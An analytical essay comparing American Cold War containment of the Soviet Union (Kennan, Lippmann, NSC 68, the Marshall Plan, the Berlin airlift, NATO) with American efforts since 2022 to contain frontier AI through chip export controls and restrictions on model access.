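# When containment succeeds, and whether its conditions hold for frontier AI

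## What containment means, for a rival state and for a technology

Containment is a policy of keeping a rival, or the spread of a dangerous capability, within limits over a long time and by means short of a war to eliminate it. The United States followed such a policy toward the Soviet Union from 1947 until the Soviet state broke up in 1991, and that contest gave the word its meaning. Since 2022 American governments have tried something similar with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They first limited who could buy the advanced chips that such models need, and in June 2026 they limited who could use two of the models themselves. The Cold War record suggests three conditions for success: a vital interest at stake, means equal to the task, and partners who see the same threat. Whether AI policy meets them depends partly on what the policy is trying to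 contain, and people now use the word for quite different things. (Engineers also use it for isolating an AI system inside a test environment, which is a separate subject.)

### Where the word comes from

In February 1946 Joseph Stalin gave a speech calling for a rapid industrial build-up that alarmed officials in Washington. The State Department asked George Kennan, its chargé d'affaires in Moscow, to explain what the Soviet leadership wanted. He answered on 22 February with a cable of about 5,000 words, now known as the 'Long Telegram' (1946). Kennan argued that Soviet hostility had causes inside Russia. Its rulers had always felt insecure, and Marxist doctrine gave them a reason to treat the outside world as an enemy, so friendly gestures from abroad would not change their minds. But he also thought they were cautious. They had no fixed plan, took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew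 when they met strong resistance, and they were still much weaker than the West as a whole. He concluded that the United States could solve the problem without a general war, though he did not use the word "containment" in the cable.

In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947) called for "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He signed the article "X" because he still worked for the State Department. He wrote that the United States should answer Soviet pressure with "counter-force" wherever that pressure moved, and that years of frustration would then lead to either the break-up of Soviet power or its gradual mellowing. Much of the article has little to do with force. Kennan wanted the United States to put its demands in a form that Moscow could accept without losing face, and he thought the outcome would depend largely on how well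 the United States ran its own affairs.

Kennan's article uses the word "containment" in only three sentences, according to an official history quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*. Kennan thought the Truman administration made the policy more belligerent and more military than he had intended, and he left the Foreign Service in 1950. He had also not specified which places were worth defending, and he later tried to do so by ranking American interests.

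### Appeasement, rollback and détente

Appeasement gives a rival something it wants in the hope of satisfying it. In Washington, Henry Wallace, a former vice president, came closest to this when he urged Truman to be conciliatory. A University of Delaware account contrasts Wallace's advice with Kennan's and dates Truman's choice of containment to late 1947.

A government that pursues rollback goes further than containment and tries to take back what its rival already holds or bring down the rival's regime. When Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, President Eisenhower refused to intervene, mainly because he feared a third world war, leaving the Soviet Union with what it already held. Containment also excludes preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. American Foreign Relations' *Containment* describes Kennan's policy as a promise of long-run victory without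 a preventive war.

Détente, the relaxation of tension through negotiation, is harder to classify, but it seems to have been a form of containment that pursued the same aim by different methods. The historian John Lewis Gaddis takes this view in an essay for the Hoover Institution. Richard Nixon, who signed arms-control agreements with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow in 1972, offered arms talks and the prospect of economic help in return for Soviet restraint abroad. Ronald Reagan's policy is also hard to classify. The encyclopedia entry *Containment and Détente* states that rollback became the prime American doctrine under Reagan, whereas Gaddis doubts that Reagan ever set out to destroy the Soviet Union and thinks he wanted it to evolve into something else.

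A definition of containment that covers everything from summit meetings to an arms build-up is of limited use as a guide to policy. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out that Kennan's idea ruled out war and appeasement but gave rather little guidance about the many choices in between. The same problem arises with AI, where calling a policy containment indicates what it avoids but leaves open the hard decisions about what to restrict, and from whom.

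### Two different things to contain

A rival state has leaders. They can lose heart, strike bargains or conclude that expansion no longer pays, and containment works on them. According to Gaddis's Hoover Institution essay, the American goal was to persuade the Soviets to change their behaviour until there was nothing left to contain, and the policy was supposed to expire at that point. By the end of 1991 it had. (How much credit the policy deserves is another matter. Gaddis himself puts the outcome of the Reagan years down to some mixture of strategy and luck.)

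A capability has no leaders and cannot mellow as a rival state can, so success in containing it is measured by how long its spread is delayed. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a prominent early attempt to apply Kennan's term to AI, though others may have done so before him. His *Containment for AI* (2024) begins with the history of inventions. In the 1440s Europe had a single printing press of Gutenberg's kind, in Mainz; fifty years later it had about 1,000. If a prince had kept presses out of his lands for twenty of those years, he would have gained twenty years, but no change of heart among printers would ever have allowed him to stop trying.

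Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* claims that small models from Qwen, a Chinese model family, perform at about the level of the frontier models of a year earlier and can run on an iPhone. If this is roughly right, how much it undermines containment depends on whether the target is a rival state or a dangerous technology. In a contest between states, the gap matters, so a country whose models stay a year ahead keeps its advantage even though last year's abilities are now everywhere. For a danger such as the ability to break into computer networks, the absolute level matters, because once a criminal's model is good enough for the job, the existence of a better one elsewhere doesn't by itself protect anyone.

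Suleyman wants to contain both the proliferation of AI and the harm it does once it has spread, through measures that include regulation, safety engineering, audits, licences and treaties. He takes Kennan as his model for the breadth of the effort, but writes that this is "not containment in the geopolitical sense". His scheme has no adversary like the Soviet Union, and the balance he seeks is between "humans and their tools".

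Most American policy has aimed to contain China rather than the technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a "containment strategy" under President Biden that restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise. Part of the motive was a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. Gray, in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, applies the phrase "economic containment" to American policy toward China more broadly. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026), a former US ambassador to Moscow, rejects "full-blown containment" and recommends something between it and unlimited cooperation. By containment he means something close to a complete economic break. Kennan's containment did not require that,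 so McFaul's middle way might well count as containment in Kennan's sense.

These aims can conflict. Suleyman's version depends on international treaties, so China has to be a partner, whereas the rivalry version targets China. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, in The American Conservative, proposes that the United States beat China by spreading American AI so widely that the rest of the world comes to depend on it, while keeping restrictions for adversary governments and for capabilities of clear military use. That may be a sensible way to compete with a rival, but it would also speed up the diffusion that worries Suleyman. Someone focused on the rivalry would see a defect in the licensing he favours, because it would bind American developers without doing anything in particular to hold China back.

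### Grades of success

A policy that fails to keep a capability from its target may still have achieved something. Four grades of success are worth telling apart, whether the target is a state, a firm or a criminal group:

- Denial: the target never gets the capability.
- Delay: the target gets it later than it otherwise would.
- Higher cost: the target gets it, perhaps on time, but spends more money, talent or effort that it could have used elsewhere.
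- Slower spread, with time to build defences: the capability reaches new hands slowly enough for the people it endangers to prepare.

Suleyman is pessimistic about denial because he believes that every foundational technology ends up cheap and widespread. He calls nuclear weapons at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". Part of his evidence is the thousands of deployed warheads and the long list of accidents and close calls. These show that nuclear weapons are dangerous in the hands of states that have them, but they are weak evidence of how many other states would have built such weapons if nobody had tried to stop them, which is what matters for denial.

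The delay caused by restrictions is hard to demonstrate. It is the time they add to the lag, which is how far one group of models trails the frontier on some measure. Suppose a country's best models trail by twelve months. If they would have trailed by nine months anyway, because the country started later or has fewer experienced engineers, then the restrictions added three months. Researchers can try to measure the twelve-month lag, but nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the restrictions, so every estimate of delay depends on a judgement about it.

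When the aim of containment is to give defenders time, the measure of success is different again, because it depends on what they get done. For example, a policy might keep a model that is very good at finding software flaws out of general circulation for six months. That delay is valuable if software companies use it to repair the flaws, but has almost no benefit if they do nothing.

### What containment costs the container

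A government has to weigh any of these gains against what it gives up. Gaddis's Hoover Institution essay recounts that American defence spending tripled within a year after Truman's officials adopted NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that treated every part of the world as important. The cost of technology controls is mostly lost business. McFaul estimates that a sharp economic break with China would cost more than $1 trillion in American sales over a decade, and that trying to separate the semiconductor industry alone would hurt firms in friendly places, Taiwan above all. His $1 trillion figure is for a break far broader than controls on AI, so it cannot serve as an estimate for them. His point about Taiwan applies more directly, since the partners whose help a policy needs may be the ones that lose business.

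Using export restrictions to delay a rival now may also weaken a government's ability to do so later. The American Conservative grants that restrictions can work for a while, but argues that they give buyers a reason to find other suppliers, which tend to stay in business afterwards. This is a general argument about incentives, and how quickly substitutes appear will vary greatly by product.

Containment can also deprive a country of talent. The restrictions of June 2026 covered foreign nationals, including researchers at American laboratories, although, as Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* points out, the United States built its lead partly on people from abroad. Rivals can also impose restrictions of their own. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* cites reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss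 export bans on their best models. Kennan saw a less tangible risk, and ended the Long Telegram by warning that the greatest danger in coping with Soviet communism was that Americans would come to resemble their opponents.

### What there is to control in frontier AI

To make a frontier model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program contains adjustable numbers called weights, and Suleyman puts their count in the trillions for leading models. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs. When training ends, the weights are in effect the model, a very large computer file that anyone with a copy can run on suitable hardware. A government can try to control frontier AI at four places.

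Compute, the computing power for training and running models, comes from chips housed in data centres. Both the chips and the data centres are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. Advanced chips also pass through chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot easily bypass. American controls began at these chokepoints.

The weights are much harder to guard, because a copy works exactly as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. A thief who takes them has the whole model. Some developers deliberately publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open release, and the result is called an open-weight model. Users can retrain it, for instance to remove safeguards against misuse. The developer cannot recall it, so denial is no longer possible for that level of ability.

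Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can therefore shut off access, and the events of June 2026 showed that a government can make it do so. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. According to Business Standard, the Commerce Department had reportedly told their developer, Anthropic, to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. That group included many of Anthropic's own staff, so the order effectively required the company to switch the models off.

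A model's abilities can also leak through hosted access, by a method called distillation. A developer asks someone else's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, though its developer never sees the original's weights. Any answer a provider sells could therefore help train a competitor's model, and to prevent this the provider has to distinguish customers who are copying the model from those who just ask a lot of questions.

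The fourth place is know-how, meaning methods, training tricks and judgement about which experiments to run. Some of it is in published papers, and much is in the heads of a mobile group of engineers. A government can restrict hiring, visas or publication, but it cannot remove knowledge that engineers already have.

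## The three conditions and where they come from

A government that cannot guard chips, weights, hosted access and know-how equally has to decide which matters most, what it can afford and whose help it needs. Cold War strategists faced the same decisions about territory. The three conditions for successful containment come from their answers, which they worked out over about forty years, often disagreeing with one another.

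### Vital interests

In his 1947 article, Kennan wanted Soviet pressure met "at every point". Taken literally, this would give a remote mountain province the same claim on American help as the Ruhr coalfield. Leffler (2006), in *Remembering George Kennan*, notes that Kennan came to regret the phrase. By the time the article appeared, he was running the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff, where he had to decide what to defend first.

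Kennan's answer started from industrial capacity. He counted only five regions that could produce modern military strength in quantity: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Rhine valley with its adjacent industrial areas, the Soviet Union and Japan. Time's *Swing of the Pendulum*, a review of one of his later books, quotes the list. The Soviet Union was already under Communist control, so the first task of American policy was to keep the other four from following.

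These regions differed from others in combining natural resources, industry and skilled workers. A hostile country without that combination might be unpleasant, but it could not threaten North America. In April 1947 Kennan wrote that the only really dangerous possibility was that German technical skill might join with Russian physical resources. In September 1948 he told the National War College that even a few years of union between Russia and Europe could produce enough strength to threaten North America. The Diplomat's *George Kennan's Geopolitics of the Far East* (2015) quotes a later book in which Kennan wrote more generally that the chief danger was a hostile power controlling most of the physical resources of Europe and Asia.

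On this account, a vital interest is something a state will bear heavy and lasting burdens to protect, because losing it would endanger the state's own security. The policy that follows is strongpoint defence, which protects only the places that matter most, as opposed to perimeter defence, which protects every place a rival might attack. In Asia, Kennan wanted to keep Japan out of the Communist sphere and hold offshore bases in places such as Okinawa and the Philippines, and he thought little else there was important. He told colleagues not to dwell on Mao's victory in China. He strongly disliked President Truman's promise to support free peoples wherever armed minorities or outside powers threatened them, because he wanted to spend money only where it would do the most good.

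This scheme had a gap from the beginning. Greece and Italy were not on the list of five, yet Leffler reports that Kennan thought neither could be allowed to fall to its own Communists, in case more important countries followed. If one country's fall can influence others, a list of industrial regions is not enough to decide what to defend.

Kennan's later account of what he meant calls for some caution. *American Foreign Relations* calls it curious that such a careful stylist chose a military metaphor for an idea he later described as non-military, and notes that he never sent the explanatory letter he wrote to Lippmann in 1948. *Mr. X and Containment* argues that his idea had military implications from the start. But the evidence for his ranking of regions does not depend on his memory, because the ranking already appears in the lectures and planning papers from 1947 and 1948 that Leffler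 quotes.

### Achievable means

Walter Lippmann, the most influential American newspaper columnist of the time, had stated a rule about means four years before Kennan's article. Claremont Review of Books' *Shielding the Republic* quotes it from his 1943 book on American foreign policy. A country must bring its commitments and its power into balance, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". By a commitment he meant an obligation abroad that might in the end require a war. By power he meant the force needed to prevent that war or win it, and he included whatever reinforcements dependable allies would send. So the rule amounts to a simple inequality:

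commitments + reserve ≤ own force + force of dependable allies

Army Talks' *U.S. Foreign Policy* (1944), an abridgement of the book for American soldiers in Europe, gives a plainer version: people must pay for what they want, and want only what they are willing to pay for. Lippmann's evidence came from American history. In 1823 President Monroe declared that the United States would resist new European empires in the Americas. It could make such a large promise because the British navy stood behind it, which most Americans never knew or had forgotten. Then in 1898 the United States took Guam and the Philippines, far beyond the reach of that arrangement, and did not build the power to hold them. *Beyond the American Century*, a study of Lippmann's strategic thought, adds that Washington conceded naval superiority in Asian waters to Japan and refused to station adequate forces in the Philippines.

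Lippmann called an excess of commitments over power insolvency. Huntington (1987), in *Coping with the Lippmann Gap*, called it the "Lippmann gap". He also adopted Lippmann's claim that the gap causes trouble at home as well as abroad, because people quarrel bitterly over a foreign policy that requires more than the country has.

In 1947 Lippmann applied the rule to containment. Lippmann, in *The Cold War* (1987), a reprint of his reply to the "X" article, agreed with Kennan that Soviet power would expand unless it met American power. He thought the proposed method was a "strategic monstrosity", for several reasons:

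- The United States had a strong navy and air force but no adequate reserve of infantry, and the Soviet Union had to be contained on land.
- Congress would have to write a blank cheque in advance or vote on each crisis separately, and in the second case help would come too late.
- The State Department would have to decide how much of American industry's output went to each foreign country, which a free economy would not permit.
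- The countries around the Soviet border were weak, and a weak ally is a liability that uses up money, troops and prestige.
- Moscow would choose where and how to compete, and Washington would only respond.

Most of these objections depend on the phrase "at every point". They have much less force against Kennan's work on the planning staff, where he had dropped that idea in practice. He and Lippmann both wanted to put western Europe first. By late 1948 Kennan was pressing for talks on a mutual withdrawal of American and Soviet forces, which was close to the settlement that Lippmann preferred to containment.

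Lippmann's critique was a moderately good forecast. *Why Containment Can Stop the China Threat*, in The National Interest, credits him with seeing that the Soviet decline would take far longer than Kennan's ten to fifteen years and that the United States would end up defending weak positions and abhorrent allies, but faults him for thinking that the country could not bear this. He was probably also wrong about the economy. Gaddis's Hoover Institution essay draws on the political scientist Aaron Friedberg's finding that American distrust of big government limited how far presidents could mobilise the economy. They had to rely on private industry, which innovated in ways that Soviet planners could not match.

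### Two ways to balance the account

Lippmann's inequality can hold because commitments are small or because power is large, and Gaddis built his history of containment on that difference. Under what he calls asymmetrical containment, a government treats its means as limited and fits its interests to them. It separates vital interests from peripheral ones and answers a challenge at a time and place it chooses, perhaps with different tools from its rival's. Kennan's economic aid to Europe was asymmetrical, and so was Eisenhower's threat to answer a limited attack in one place with other means, including nuclear weapons.

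Symmetrical containment means responding wherever the rival acts and at the same level. Its supporters had serious objections to preparing only for the important places. A place that looked peripheral could suddenly become vital, as South Korea did in 1950, and an unprepared government might then have to choose between escalating and doing nothing.

The main text of this school is *NSC 68*, a National Security Council report to President Truman dated 7 April 1950. Its principal author, Paul Nitze, was a friend of Kennan's and a lifelong opponent of his policy views. NSC 68 rejects the idea of defending only strongpoints, on the grounds that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere" (reprinted in *Reading the American Past*). Nitze thought that the United States could pay for a defence on this scale because military spending would stimulate the economy. On paper, NSC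 68 therefore keeps to Lippmann's rule, since it proposes to raise power until it covers the very large commitments it accepts.

The tripling of defence spending that followed is weaker evidence for Nitze's argument than it may seem. According to Air Force Magazine (2000), the government had neither implemented nor formally approved NSC 68 when the Korean War broke out. The war prompted the increase, and it's hard to say how much NSC 68 would have raised spending on its own. The drawback of symmetrical containment became clear later in Vietnam, where, by Gaddis's account, the enemy controlled the nature and extent of the fighting throughout.

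Gaddis intended the distinction to describe a pattern in the behaviour of particular administrations, not to serve as a general theory. Reagan broke the pattern by expanding American means while still choosing where to compete.

### Shared threat perception

A government that counts its allies' forces as part of its own power needs to know when those allies will support it. After 1945, most of the industrial world sided with the United States, the strongest state, although traditional balance-of-power theory predicts that states will join together against the strongest. Gaddis remarks that so much power had met remarkably little resistance.

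The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The origins of alliances* that states ally against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. He identified four sources of threat.

- Aggregate power: population, industry and military strength taken together.
- Proximity: a nearby state can do more harm than a distant one.
- Offensive capability: forces that can seize territory are more alarming than forces that can only hold it.
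- Perceived intent: states fear a neighbour more if they believe that it wants to expand.

A western European government in 1948 could easily apply the list. The United States had more aggregate power than the Soviet Union, but it was an ocean away. The Soviet army was close and could attack overland, and few officials in Paris or London thought Stalin's intentions were benign.

The alternative to balancing is bandwagoning, in which a state joins the side it fears. If states usually balance, a rival that grabs a small country frightens the neighbours into resisting, so the containing power can lose a few places without containment failing. If states usually bandwagon, each loss leads to another, and the containing power cannot safely give up any country. Kennan's worry about Greece and Italy was a bandwagoning argument, and the sentence about a defeat anywhere applied the same argument to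 the whole world. The dispute between strongpoint and perimeter defence is therefore partly a factual one about how third countries behave.

Walt found that balancing was the more common response, based mainly on his study of alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. The 1930s fit his theory less well because several eastern European states aligned with Germany, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler. Perceived intent is also hard to test, because a historian who already knows that two states became allies can easily find signs that they feared the same enemy. Records of what governments said and spent before joining an alliance are safer evidence.

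In a 1989 article, "The Case for Finite Containment", Walt applied this reasoning to American strategy. He argued for containing the Soviet Union in the industrial regions of western Europe and East Asia and for protecting Persian Gulf oil, while staying out of most conflicts in the developing world. Walt clearly drew on Kennan, but he added a reason to think that the narrower policy was safe. If most states balance, the United States does not have to fight in unimportant places to keep its major allies.

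No author appears to have stated the three conditions together as the conditions for successful containment. The closest single passage is Lippmann's 1943 rule, which covers commitments, power and dependable allies, but he offered it as a rule for foreign policy in general, and it assumes that allies are dependable. The three conditions are pieced together from the works of Kennan, Lippmann, Gaddis and Walt, and there is no reason to suppose that all four would have endorsed the set.

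### How the conditions affect one another

The three conditions are connected. Shared threat perception adds to means, because partners who fear the same threat contribute resources. Samuel Huntington, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, thought that American policy stayed solvent for almost a quarter of a century after 1945 because of American strength, the close association with Britain and France, and the recovery of Germany and Japan. The United States at first had to defend Germany and Japan, but they later contributed to the defence.

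An interest defined too widely can have the reverse effect. Lippmann argued that a coalition of weak border states would drain American resources and frighten the western Europeans, who would see themselves as the battlefield in somebody else's war and look for a way to stay neutral. They mostly didn't, and many of them joined NATO in 1949, but his mechanism is still plausible. Partners assess the intentions of the containing state as well as those of its target, and they may come to fear containment more than the threat it is meant to counter.

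Means can also substitute for agreement, at least for a while. A powerful state can press a supplier to join an embargo even if the supplier doubts the embargo's purpose.

Suppose several suppliers make a product that the target needs, and any one of them could meet the target's whole demand. The embargo then holds only if none of them sells. If each of n suppliers complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all comply is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, this is 0.73 for three suppliers and 0.35 for ten. For ten suppliers to have a joint chance of 0.9, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99. The chance also falls over time. If 0.9 is each supplier's chance of complying in a single year, and each year is independent of the others, three suppliers have about a 4% chance of all complying for ten years.

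Independence is a poor assumption when one power can pressure all the suppliers at once. Suppose this power is resolute with probability 0.75, in which case every supplier complies. Otherwise it is distracted, and each supplier independently complies with probability 0.6. The average supplier complies with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. The chance that all n suppliers comply is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6ⁿ, which is much higher than the 0.9ⁿ implied by full independence when there are many suppliers.

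| Number of suppliers | Chance that none defects, if each decides independently | Chance that none defects, if all respond to one power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Under common pressure, containment depends almost entirely on the leading power's resolve and hardly at all on the number of suppliers. When that power loses interest, an average of four suppliers in ten defect together. Suppliers may also influence one another. Once one sells to the target, the rest are giving up business for nothing, so more are likely to sell too.

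The assumption that one defector can ruin the embargo won't always hold either. If the defector is a small firm that can meet only 5% of the target's demand, the policy may survive. The formula also leaves out a drawback of pressure, which is that a supplier that complies without sharing the fear has good reason to look for products and customers that the leading power cannot restrict.

### Problems with the scheme

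Politicians can call almost anything vital once they have decided to defend it. South Korea lay outside Kennan's five regions, and the United States fought for it anyway. If heavy spending proves that an interest was vital, then the claim that containment works where vital interests are at stake means little more than that it works where governments try hard. We can avoid this problem by relying on reasons that officials gave before the crisis and on a criterion that doesn't involve spending. Kennan's industrial regions meet both requirements.

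A criterion can pass this test and still be wrong. In 1943 Lippmann called the defence of South America a vital interest, partly because hostile aircraft based there would threaten the United States. *Beyond the American Century* cites sceptics who pointed out that a German army in Brazil would be no nearer to the United States than it had been in Europe, and would still have to cross jungles and mountains.

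There are also very few cases. Three conditions that can each hold or fail give eight combinations, but the Cold War was a single contest across several regions. Events in one region affected others, so they can't be treated as separate cases. Hindsight also makes the history look neater than it was. According to an essay on Kennan in The National Interest, later strategists turned containment into a partial myth.

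A historian can partly get around this by checking, within each case, whether the results changed when a condition changed during the policy, and whether the people involved acted for the reasons the theory gives. This evidence is useful, but it won't yield reliable odds of success. The conditions are better for identifying where a policy might fail than for predicting when it will succeed.

A more troubling possibility is that containment succeeded mostly because of the Soviet Union's own caution and failings. If the Soviet leaders were as cautious as Kennan believed, they needed little deterring. Lippmann complained that the plan rested on an optimistic guess about Soviet weakness, with no margin for bad luck. The Hoover Institution essay lists two advantages that the United States and its allies did not control: conditions in the later twentieth century favored democracy and capitalism,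 and the Soviet Union's brutality and incompetence cost it whatever appeal it once had.

Kennan's defenders can partly reply that his theory predicted the internal decay, but other theories would predict it too. The target's own weakness may well be a fourth condition, though only for rival states, since a capability cannot mellow as a state can.

Thies (2022), in *Why Containment Works*, challenges the scheme from the opposite direction. He re-examines five cases from the Cold War and after, and argues that critics have often underrated containment. In his view, a superpower's resources are so vast that the United States could easily thwart Libya, Iraq and Iran without open war. He thinks containment was working well against Saddam Hussein's Iraq and that the 2003 invasion was unnecessary. If he is right, a superpower can nearly always find the means, and may not need much agreement from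 anyone else.

That conclusion probably holds for the kind of case he names. Libya, Iraq and Iran are all far weaker than the United States, and none was one of Kennan's five centres, so the conclusion may not extend to a rival of comparable size. A state's total resources are also a poor guide to whether it has the right instrument, as Lippmann argued about a navy and the interior of Eurasia. Thies compares containment with striking first, but a policy can easily be better than a preventive war and still not be worthwhile. Nearly four decades into the Cold War, a Cato Institute paper rightly answered the claim that containment had stood the test of time by raising the question of what it was being compared to.

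### Four questions for every case

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask about any attempt at containment, whether it aims at a state or at a capability.

1. **What was at stake?** The best evidence is a reason that officials gave before the crisis, together with some measure of what the loss would have done to the state's security.
2. **By what means, and at what cost?** The instruments have to suit the particular task, and the state has to be able to go on paying for them as long as the policy lasts. The cost includes what partners lose.
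3. **Who shared the fear?** Some partners join because they see the same danger and others because a stronger state pressed them. The two may behave alike for years, until the pressure eases.
4. **What resulted?** The answer should give the grade of success, from denial downwards, and an estimate, however rough, of what would have happened without the policy.

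## Western Europe, 1947 to 1991

Western Europe is the standard example of successful containment. From 1947 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, no country there came under Soviet control, and the two superpowers never went to war over it. All three conditions seem to have held, although governments had to work hard to bring about the second and third.

### Why the Ruhr and Britain mattered

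The original American occupation directive for Germany followed the ideas of Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau and limited the economy to the minimum that the population needed. *To Save a City* (Miller, 1998), a US Air Force history of the Berlin airlift, reports that this proved impractical and that a more liberal directive replaced it in July 1947. The Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, lay in the British occupation zone, which had to import food even in good times. Britain and the United States were therefore paying to feed people whose industry they were restricting.

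The Rhine valley and Britain were both among Kennan's five centres of industrial power. The United States had an interest in making the Ruhr productive as well as in keeping it out of Soviet hands. An idle Ruhr would have been little use to Moscow, at least for a while, but it would also have left western Europe short of coal, and France and Italy had large Communist parties ready to benefit from the hardship. According to Leffler, Kennan wanted recovery to begin in the Rhine coalfields. He expected more coal to restart factories across western Europe and ease the region's shortage of dollars to buy American goods, which would give people some hope and reduce support for the Communists.

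Britain had heavy industry and airfields from which American bombers could reach the Soviet Union, but the war had nearly bankrupted it. Early in 1947 the British government announced that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and the United States took over.

These reasons predate the crises of 1948, so officials did not invent them afterwards as excuses. The Soviet government also valued the Ruhr. Stalin wanted access to its coal and had proposed international control of the region, which would have given him a say in running it.

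### Aid, aircraft and a treaty

In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece and Turkey. His sweeping promise in the same speech, which Kennan disliked, became the Truman Doctrine. In May Kennan told his planning staff that Europe's problems were political and needed economic remedies. Secretary of State George Marshall offered such a remedy on 5 June, when he invited European governments to draw up a joint recovery programme. He did not exclude the Soviet Union, but it objected to revealing its economic plans, refused to take part, and pressed its satellites to refuse too.

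The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) puts the aid at about $13.3 billion for 16 countries from 1948 to mid-1952. More than 90% of it was grants. Britain received about a quarter, France a fifth, and Italy and West Germany a little over a tenth each.

The State Department attached conditions to the money because it feared that the Europeans would simply list what they wanted. They had to commit to production programmes, stabilise their currencies and budgets, lower trade barriers and set up an organisation to coordinate the work. Each government also had to match American grants with an equal sum in its own currency, and it needed American approval to spend that sum on projects such as power plants and railways. The Americans used this power sparingly, but they threatened to cut off Italy for failing to adopt recommended programmes, and they withheld aid from Greece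 in April 1950.

The Marshall Plan's first-year appropriation of $4 billion was about 13% of the American federal budget, a very large share for one foreign programme. Its total over all the years was about 5% of a single year's American GDP, or a little over 1% a year. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* reports that the aid hardly exceeded 2.5% of the recipient countries' national product. The United States could afford the plan, and Congress could have stopped it at any of four annual votes.

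Money alone would not have been enough in Berlin. The western powers governed the city's western sectors, which lay over a hundred miles inside the Soviet occupation zone. When they introduced a new currency in their parts of Germany in June 1948, the Soviet authorities cut road, rail and water routes to those sectors. No written agreement guaranteed the western powers access by land, but the four occupying powers had agreed in writing on three air corridors in 1945 because they were worried about collisions.

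The western allies used the corridors to supply more than two million people in western Berlin. According to Joint Base Charleston, an American military base, they delivered more than 2.3 million tons on over 278,000 flights between 26 June 1948 and 30 September 1949. That averages about 5,000 tons a day, much of it coal, or roughly two kilograms per person. At the height of the operation, a transport aircraft landed at Tempelhof airport every 45 seconds.

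The airlift suited the problem because Soviet soldiers could stop a train with a barrier, but could stop an aircraft only by risking a fatal collision or shooting it down. Stalin didn't try, and on 12 May 1949 he lifted the blockade. The allies kept flying for several more months to build up stocks. Lippmann had warned that Moscow would choose where and how to compete. It did so in Berlin, but the allies responded with air transport, which they were better at.

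On 4 April 1949 twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The forces behind this promise were weak. In mid-1948 the western commanders in Germany had prepared an emergency plan to retreat to the Rhine and hold a line there, abandoning most of western Germany. By Lippmann's rule, the treaty was insolvent when signed, since it committed its members to defend territory their armies could not hold.

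The United States and its Western European allies never raised enough troops to match the Soviet army. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States sent more divisions to Europe, and in 1952 the allies set a target of about 96 divisions, including American troops and reserves. They fell far short because the cost was too high. Eisenhower then relied on the nuclear threat, which cost much less than a matching army. The threat became less credible in the late 1950s, once the Soviet Union could strike American cities in return. American troops in Europe, usually around 300,000 or more, made it somewhat more credible, because a Soviet attack would kill Americans from the first day and make it very hard for a president to stay out.

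Containment was expensive. American defence spending was about 14% of GDP in 1953 and still about 6% in the mid-1980s, when NATO's European members were spending a little over 3%. Only part of the American spending was for Europe. Many western estimates put the Soviet share at 15% or more in the 1980s, so the West, whose economy was much larger, was also spending a smaller share of it on defence.

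### How the allies came to agree

Lundestad (1986), in *Empire by Invitation*, argues that American expansion after the Second World War was more striking than Soviet expansion, because the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas. The title refers to western European governments asking for this American expansion, which is why it met so little resistance there. By early 1948 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, was urging an American commitment. That March, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, a mutual defence pact, partly to show Congress that Europeans would help themselves. By Miller's account, Congress would not fund an organisation that was so European, and American officials thought it too small to defend the continent. They looked for a wider alliance that would include Denmark, Iceland and Portugal.

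Americans also needed persuading. In the early autumn of 1947 only half of them had heard of the Marshall Plan, and many of those opposed it. The administration sent cabinet members around the country to give speeches, and a citizens' committee of over 300 prominent people lobbied for it. By December two-thirds of the public had heard of the plan, and only 17% were against it.

Two months later, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. The Senate then approved the plan by 69 votes to 17, and the House by 329 to 74. The Congressional Research Service credits the result partly to the coup, though polls suggest that public opinion had largely shifted in the plan's favor before then. The Berlin blockade did more for the military alliance, pushing the Brussels Treaty states and the United States into detailed joint planning. Soviet threats also helped persuade Norway to join.

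American policy had helped provoke both the Czechoslovak coup and the Berlin blockade. In November 1947 Kennan wrote that the Communists' loss of momentum in western Europe was making Moscow tighten its grip on the east, and that it would have to "clamp down completely on Czechoslovakia". The blockade followed moves by the western powers to unite their zones of Germany. So containment produced some of the evidence that convinced its supporters. But it would be unfair to call the danger an American invention, because Moscow could have responded less harshly.

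The allies had different fears. France feared Germany, which had invaded it twice in thirty years, at least as much as it feared the Soviet Union. The treaty of alliance that Britain and France signed at Dunkirk in March 1947 named Germany as the danger. Stalin also wanted to prevent a strong, united Germany outside his control. An American army in Germany reassured the French about both Germany and the Soviet Union. Their parliament still rejected a plan in 1954 for a European army that would have included German soldiers. West Germany instead joined NATO the following year, after promising not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

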